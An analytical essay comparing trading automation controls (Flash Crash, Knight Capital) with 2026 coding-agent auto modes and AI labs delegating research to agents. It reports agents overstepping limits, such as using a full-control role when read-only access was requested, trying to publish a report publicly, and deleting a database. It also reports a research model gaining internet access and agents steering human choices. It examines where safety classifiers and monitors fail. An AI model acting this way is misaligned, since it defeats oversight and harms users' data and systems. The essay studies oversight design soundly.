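On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account. The market was already volatile when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm instructed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went, so it would sell twice as fast if panic doubled the volume.

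The algorithm started at 2:32 p.m. and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place until trading resumed with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to recover.

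Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Most securities had returned to normal prices by 3:08. These findings took almost five months to produce and appear in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

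Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which counts against blaming them for the fall. They and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The algorithm's role is disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the algorithm never placed orders designed to trade immediately, while other researchers found that half of its orders were designed to do so. People had approved the sale but had not set a price at which it should stop.

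The pause worked in the futures market partly because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. Shares trade in many places, so when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares that day to let its human market makers look for buyers, orders could go to exchanges that had not slowed. An exchange that stops to consult people can lose trades to one that does not, unless both have to stop.

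### Limits that apply to everyone

The SEC responded by approving halts that stop trading in an individual share on every exchange at once. American exchanges later added price bands. Shares in most large companies normally cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every exchange for five minutes. The SEC also approved clearer rules for cancelling obviously mistaken trades. CFTC chair Gary Gensler told the same Senate hearing that futures exchanges were already required to have safeguards such as price bands, maximum order sizes and pauses.

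The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires a broker to have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order exceeds preset credit or capital limits, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Before the rule, some brokers gave customers "naked access", which let them send orders to an exchange without passing through the broker's checks. The checks take a little time, so brokers that skipped them could offer fast traders an advantage. By the critics' reasoning, competition should eliminate such checks. Schapiro said the rule effectively banned naked access. All brokers now have to run the checks, so a careful broker no longer loses customers to one that skips them.

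Since 2018, European Union rules have gone further by requiring algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Most of these measures are limits that are always in force, and none requires a person to approve a trade. At the hearing, Schapiro ruled out a return to "the days of trading crowds on exchange floors".

### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, showed how much can go wrong when a firm does not apply such limits. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update in late July 2012. A technician was supposed to copy new code to eight servers but missed one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program had originally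 counted completed trades to determine when to stop, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count. The new software reused the signal that switched the old program on.

On 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC pointed out that they had offered a chance to fix the problem in time. When trading began, the faulty server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades involving 397 million shares.

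Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up as the market opened, in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to send bad orders too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for every minute of the malfunction. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

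Supervision was too slow here, and an automatic block on the account would have worked much better. But the SEC also concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Consulting a person at that stage would have been useful because Knight updated its software far less often than it traded. A $200 check that reliably caught this kind of error would pay for itself even if the chance of a $460 million loss were only one in 2.3 million.

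Knight would have borne that loss itself, so a disregard for harm to others does not explain why it skipped the check. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data. It fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls. The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, but it did not prevent the disaster. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule without considering what would happen if its order router malfunctioned.

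### Why consultation ended but limits survived

Stock trading supports much of the critics' argument. Asking a person about each trade took far too long, faster firms gained from not asking, and the industry stopped asking within about a decade. No regulator tried to keep human approval of each trade. But ending consultation did not lead to full autonomy, as the critics argue it would. Regulators added automatic limits after people stopped approving individual trades, and competition has not removed those limits.

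Automatic limits were easier to add because orders reach American stock exchanges through brokers that the SEC regulates, so one rule could impose the same checks on every broker. The SEC could also make all trading venues halt together, even though by 2010 trading was spread across New York, 13 other public exchanges and more than 30 private venues. A speed race between countries would be harder to control this way.

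Trading losses also appear quickly and in money, which made both failures hard to ignore. Limits on price, order size and capital are easy to write as numbers that a computer can check. Mistakes can often be reversed. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades of 6 May, and an investor delayed by a five-minute halt can usually trade afterwards. An industry whose errors injure people or take years to discover could not rely on such remedies.

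The controls that survived also add little delay. An automatic check delays an order by a tiny fraction of a second, while a person's approval would take seconds or minutes. Trading is therefore good evidence that a regulator can protect a control that burdens every competitor slightly, but much weaker evidence about whether it could protect one that burdens them heavily.

### AI trading agents

AI agents could test these limits in a new way, because they may choose their own strategies instead of following ones people designed. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's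 Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank also thought relying on human oversight might no longer be realistic, according to an RT report carried in the Philippine Times (*AI agents could trigger market meltdown*).

The Bank's answer so far resembles the response to the Flash Crash. It is exploring "kill switches" for AI trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). A switch at one firm would help if its agent behaved like Knight's router. It would help less if hundreds of agents sold at once while each stayed within its own limits. A market-wide halt would probably matter more in that case. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has also warned that agents could collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Price bands might not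 catch this, because colluding agents could keep spreads wide without moving prices sharply.

*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders do not expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of relationships between people. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast. But if they are right about rogue agents, firms have their own reason to keep people involved in larger trading decisions, where taking a few minutes to think does little harm compared with a loss like Knight's.

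## Software agents: approval prompts replaced by automatic checks

In 2026, the makers of three leading coding agents introduced automatic checks to replace most of the agents' requests for permission. They did so even though a user whose agent waits two minutes for permission usually loses only that time, whereas a share order can lose money while a person reads it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as safe but says it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. The main alternative was a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which turned off the prompts.

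Anthropic released a preview of a third option, auto mode, in late March 2026, according to its release notes, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*. In auto mode a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and on 22 October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for Claude Code on every plan, at least in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

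### How the check works

Auto mode first applies any rules the user has written, such as "always ask before publishing code". It then lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo these edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

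By default, the classifier blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks force pushes, which overwrite the shared history of a project's code. Another rule stops the agent from deleting a database or similar resource that it didn't create and the user didn't name. The PocketOS deletion, which happened in a different company's tool, closely fits that rule.

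A user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. The permission normally covers only one action.

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. This is selective consultation, but it is triggered by repeated blocks rather than by the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants.

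Sending code, passwords or other sensitive data to an outside destination is the one category of action that stays blocked even if the user asks for it. To do it, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A user removes even this ban by writing a new list of absolute bans that leaves out the defaults. A company that wants a firmer ban can put it in centrally managed settings, which take effect before the classifier and which its developers can't override.

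Anthropic uses auto mode for its own work and has described some of the agent actions this mode has stopped. In one case, a person asked an agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website.

### The price of fewer interruptions

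A check like this can fail by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for the version released in March. Engineers tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised.

The classifier's first stage, a quick filter, wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered everything the filter had stopped. This cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

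In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". It presented the feature as an improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, and said it was no substitute for careful review of critical systems. Five months later, it made the feature the default for both groups.

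### Evidence that the prompts had failed

By then Anthropic had stronger evidence that few people were reviewing carefully. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, while the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless and an attentive reader would also approve nearly all of them. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure carelessness, but it shows that users engage with some questions far more than with others.

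An experiment measured carelessness more directly. A research firm hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have let through. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

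However, the testers were working in a practice environment, where a bad command could not have harmed them. A developer whose own company's data is at risk may read more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, since the stakes were no higher at the start than at the end.

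Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

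Those percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they don't measure the risk of either mode. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If developers follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm.

Self-selection also weakens the evidence that auto mode raises productivity. Business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes offered for review), but teams that adopt a new feature early may already be more productive, or may be taking on more work that suits agents. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

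By the break-even rule, these results make a good case against asking a typical user to approve every command. The evidence is much weaker on whether auto mode matches an attentive expert, because none of the studies measured attentive experts separately.

### Users had already stopped asking to be asked

Many users had stopped relying on the prompts long before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. About 62% of users had at some point turned off these checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly any program.

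Auto mode added a control for those users. Participants in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of an assistant's overreach. If everyone who kept the prompts reviewed that well, and dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, people would have stopped only about 45% of the dangerous actions, because a quarter of sessions were unchecked. If they had reviewed like Anthropic's testers, they would have stopped about 10%.

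Companies can replace approval prompts with automatic checks without pressure from a rival. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether.

Rivalry could still have affected how quickly the makers responded. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex on 23 April, about a month after Anthropic's preview. Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS incident, released its own Auto-review on 29 May, according to VibecodedThis's *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review*.

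| Product | Introduced in 2026 | What the automatic check reviews | When a person comes back in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Late March | Most actions beyond reading files and editing the project | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex, Auto-review | 23 April | Requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer | When the agent finds no safer route, or after repeated refusals |
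| Cursor, Auto-review | 29 May | Actions that no rule has approved and that can't run in a restricted area | When the checking model decides to ask |

OpenAI's reasons closely resemble Anthropic's. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say that frequent prompts led users to switch off all restrictions, write overly broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand. One user at OpenAI had set Codex to automatically approve any command that launched a second copy of Codex with approvals turned off. Trębacz and colleagues also cite productivity, because a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission.

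Figures from use inside OpenAI illustrate the saving. Of 10,000 actions, Codex carried out 9,280 within its restricted area, where it needs no permission. Under the old system, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, and answering those prompts at ten seconds each would have taken two hours. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, so only three reached the user.

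Cursor reports a similar pattern. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. They too cite approval fatigue.

None of the three companies gives competition as a reason, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part, since a company has little to gain by announcing that it relaxed a safeguard to keep up with a rival. Three similar releases within about ten weeks look like imitation, but they could also be separate responses to the same problem at a time when models had become good enough to do the checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that developers concentrate on automation partly because standard tests reward agents for completing tasks alone, an influence that doesn't require direct rivalry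 between products.

Firms that use these agents also face competition. In a late 2025 survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 76% of business leaders agreed that companies built around AI were starting to take market share, up from 14% a quarter earlier (KPMG (2025)). Opinion rarely moves that far in three months, so the question or the sample may have changed. But a manager who believes AI-based companies are gaining market share will find a 25% rise in output hard to ignore, even if part of that rise is due to who adopted the feature rather than the feature itself.

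Some of the push came from Cursor rather than its users. Cursor added a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" to its approval prompts and ticked it by default. A user who clicked "Run" to approve one command without unticking the box also changed the setting for later commands, as a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* explains. In another thread, *Run mode not respected*, Boudreaux objected that this violated consent and warned that companies might drop Cursor over it. The reply described the box as "an intentional nudge".

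Boudreaux's complaint is one customer's view, but it shows that competition can also lead makers to keep consulting humans when customers want it and are willing to leave. The makers also compete on safety to some extent. Anthropic's August announcement includes a comparison in which Claude Code resisted hostile instructions better than Codex did.

### Signs of drift, and signs against it

If each step towards autonomy makes the next more likely, we would expect users to watch their agents less as they grow used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined this in February 2026, before auto mode existed. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

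Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to supervising them. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens.

This is modest evidence against the idea that people simply stop paying attention. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who leave early. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's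 success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so there may have been less to correct.

The study also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is roughly what the hopeful view of delegation requires. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these and other stops. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify vague requests, and 11% were to seek approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

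Auto mode puts some of this at risk. According to Anthropic, it "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", except where the user's instructions call for them. The classifier can tell whether an action is dangerous, but it is a poor substitute for asking the user which of two harmless designs they prefer. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the February study to show how often the agent asks questions under the new default.

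Anthropic has loosened some limits since March and tightened others. The first version blocked agents from publishing code directly to a project's main branch, the shared official copy, but the current version allows it. Repeated blocks used to end an unattended session, whereas now the agent continues without running the blocked action. The list of blocked actions, however, has grown far beyond the original twenty or so. Unattended sessions also now start in manual mode, which refuses anything that would need approval unless the developer has arranged otherwise.

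Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees, and they suggest in a footnote that this could come as soon as late 2026. Such agents still wouldn't be fully autonomous, because employees have managers and can't access every system.

Surveys of large companies suggest that many are setting firmer limits on agents while using them more. In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which they prohibit autonomous AI decisions, compared with 43% in an earlier KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Over the latest quarter, the share of organisations building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%. The share requiring people to check what agents produce rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later (KPMG (2026)).

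The change appears largest among technology companies. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports that the share of these companies barring autonomous decisions in high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter, while every company surveyed was deploying agents. KPMG's second-quarter sector survey questioned only 100 leaders in each industry, all from companies with revenues of at least $1 billion (KPMG, 2026). A rise of 45 percentage points is too large for chance alone but implausibly fast for real changes in corporate policy, so some leaders may have started to describe existing rules differently.

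These answers are executives' descriptions of policy, and a rule requiring human validation can easily produce approval in name only. About half of the organisations in KPMG's latest survey had not defined any prohibited uses. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) found that 81% of technology firms were using agents across several business units or had fully built them into their work, and it warns that many lack the internal controls to match. Both firms sell advice on managing AI, so they benefit when clients think controls are important. Still, KPMG's figures show that the share of large companies with formal bans is rising, when it should be falling if competition were steadily removing human decisions.

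### Plans and finished work

Under default settings, people largely no longer approve individual actions, but they still review work before it begins and after it ends. Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes, and it normally can't edit the code until the user accepts the plan. The first option on the approval screen accepts the plan and starts the work in auto mode. Users then make one decision they take seriously instead of approving dozens of actions, mostly without much thought. However, a user in a hurry can skip planning.

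Anthropic says that agents at Adobe and Nuro, a self-driving technology company, work in auto mode and hand finished pull requests to engineers. Nuro's research agents run overnight and have results ready for review by morning. By default, auto mode's classifier blocks an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved.

That protection has a gap, because the agent can now publish directly to the main branch without opening a pull request. A team can close the gap by configuring its repository to require human approval for every change to that branch. This requirement applies whichever agent the developers use.

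Review of finished work could also become weaker, as the permission prompts did. If agents help a team submit 25% more changes and reviewers have no extra time, the average time spent reviewing each change falls by a fifth.

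## AI companies: their own research handed to AI agents

Companies that make coding agents also use them to develop the next generation of AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

Rival AI companies have an unusual reason to hurry to automate their research, because doing so gives them better AI, which they can use to automate more of it. Anthropic has written that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote that remark and predict that competition will drive AI companies to hand over their research until no person is left in the process. Their report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous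 behaviour.

### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff into three parts. AI agents take over the work itself, such as writing code and running experiments. They review other agents' work. They also decide which research to pursue and whether to take major steps such as releasing a model.

| Part of the research | What AI does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
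| Work | Writes over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic (November 2026) and leads 26% of its research work (August 2026) | Set goals, correct the agents and approve results |
| Review | Monitors agents' transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week at Anthropic | Read about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week |
| Decisions | Designs the experiments in some projects | Set the overall direction and decide on releases and other major steps |

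The figure for code is consistent with Anthropic's earlier numbers, in which Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. But the share of code Claude writes is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, since an engineer can direct every change without typing any of it.

The 26% figure is more informative. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task when an agent completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. The share of work AI led was under 1% in February. A Chinese news report, 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, gives the same numbers from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research Anthropic measured.

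*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and found that research at Anthropic could be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Six months of measurements are a weak basis for that forecast, and they depend on how the company classifies its own work. Even if Claude led all of the research, people would by definition still approve the results.

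In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the rise to 26% that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI agents. That doesn't follow, and it conflicts with their statements later in the report that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handoff and that chief executives, safety committees and other senior staff still make the consequential decisions.

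Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts its agents produce, but it reports that its monitors flag about 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of these, so at most one transcript in a million gets a human safety review. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and doesn't count the checks engineers make on an agent's output as part of their ordinary work.

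No company could have people read every transcript. At 15 minutes each, 50 million transcripts a week would take more than 300,000 full-time readers. Reading only the flagged transcripts would take about 625, which a large AI company could probably afford. Anthropic instead uses AI to filter and summarise the flags before people see them. Whether more human reading would be worth the cost depends on how many flags are false alarms.

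Anthropic also uses automatic limits on its agents. 杨 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that these limits blocked about one in 47,000 of them.

### Where people still add something

In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

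Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestions from Anthropic's best model better 51% of the time in November 2025, and those from a newer model better 64% of the time by April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the second model rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

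These results favour consulting humans selectively, if an agent can tell when doing so would help. An agent that never asked would avoid some detours but also lose many good human choices. Models have improved since April, so asking may already be less useful.

Keeping a person in charge of a decision doesn't guarantee that their judgement will affect it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agent's influence. Still, someone who approves a release after reading only an agent's summary may be approving it in name only.

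### The cost of waiting for a person

Pistillo and colleagues explain the pressure to remove people with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the original time is spent on a part that becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Anthropic has reported that Claude spends around 80% of session time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, the agent would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80. Removing the wait would cut the session to 20 minutes, making it five times as fast, while doubling the agent's speed would save only ten minutes. A company in this position would save much more time by removing the person than by making the agent faster.

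The law also explains why pressure grows as automation spreads. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and AI can do any of them almost instantly. Automating the first step cuts the project from ten hours to nine, an 11% gain in speed. Automating the ninth cuts it from two hours to one, which doubles the speed. Each step saves one hour, but that hour is a growing share of the time remaining. Under the break-even rule, asking a person becomes harder to justify because the company could do more research in the time it spends waiting.

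This is the report's best argument that each step towards full autonomy makes the next more likely. It holds even if people don't become careless or trust AI too much, because a reviewer who stays just as careful still becomes more expensive.

But the fivefold gain applies to one session, and a company's total output may rise much less. An engineer can open five sessions and answer one while another works. If each session is active a fifth of the time, the five together do as much as one session that never waits, so the engineer already gets much of the gain without giving up any decisions.

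Computing power sets another limit. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 sessions at once, and its staff keep 500 open, each running a fifth of the time and otherwise waiting for a person to answer a question. The chips are already fully occupied. Without those waits, each session would finish five times sooner, but only 100 could run at once, so the company would complete the same number per day. Some would also go in a direction a person would have rejected, wasting computing power that another experiment could have used.

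Faster work also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied that they would have to work perhaps 40 times as fast. The estimates differ so widely because nobody knows how much other limits, such as the time and chips needed to run experiments, would hold faster researchers back.

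### How much faster research has become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure the speed-up. Its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

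The estimate is uncertain and rests partly on an index that combines many tests of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. AI progress is also easiest to measure on well-defined tasks, so AI may not have improved as quickly at messier work.

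The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to a summary by the website Globaia, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. So if METR is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people still set the direction and decided on releases. This is evidence that a leading company does not yet have to give up those decisions to stay competitive.

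METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders cannot see whether human decisions were among them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, so competition also made it harder for the public to judge how much competitive pressure was changing the company.

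Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when AI research plausibly makes progress run at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic did not believe that AI was making its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By early November, the company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

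A separate check, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A company that decides when its own limit applies can postpone the consequences, even in good faith, while the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not specified which decisions.

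### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating these models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

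The September pause lasted 11 days. If OpenAI's research had sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic's had, the pause lost as much progress as 22 days would have at the earlier pace. As research gets faster, a pause of the same length loses more progress, and so does waiting for a person to answer. A company that could tolerate an 11-day pause in 2026 might find it much harder a year later.

OpenAI has since tightened its controls. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

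The switch addresses only part of a delay that OpenAI had disclosed in September. In the incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A 35-second switch saves time only after someone has decided to use it. During an emergency that produces thousands of flags, that decision could take much longer.

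Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to add controls after accidents, as OpenAI did here. The reviews required before staff use a model and before its release will be a better test of competitive pressure than the pause, because they can delay every model, not just the one that caused trouble. OpenAI has not had these reviews long enough to show whether it would keep them if a rival pulled ahead.

Older evidence is less encouraging but also weaker. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can take away ethics reviewers' influence while leaving their formal roles intact. That would be nominal approval across a whole company. The study relied on corporate documents, public statements and reports about companies with well-known disputes, so it can illustrate how reviewers lose influence but can't establish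 that competition was the cause.

### Slowing down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that METR was measuring the company's acceleration at the time. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had also called for a slowdown in an open statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

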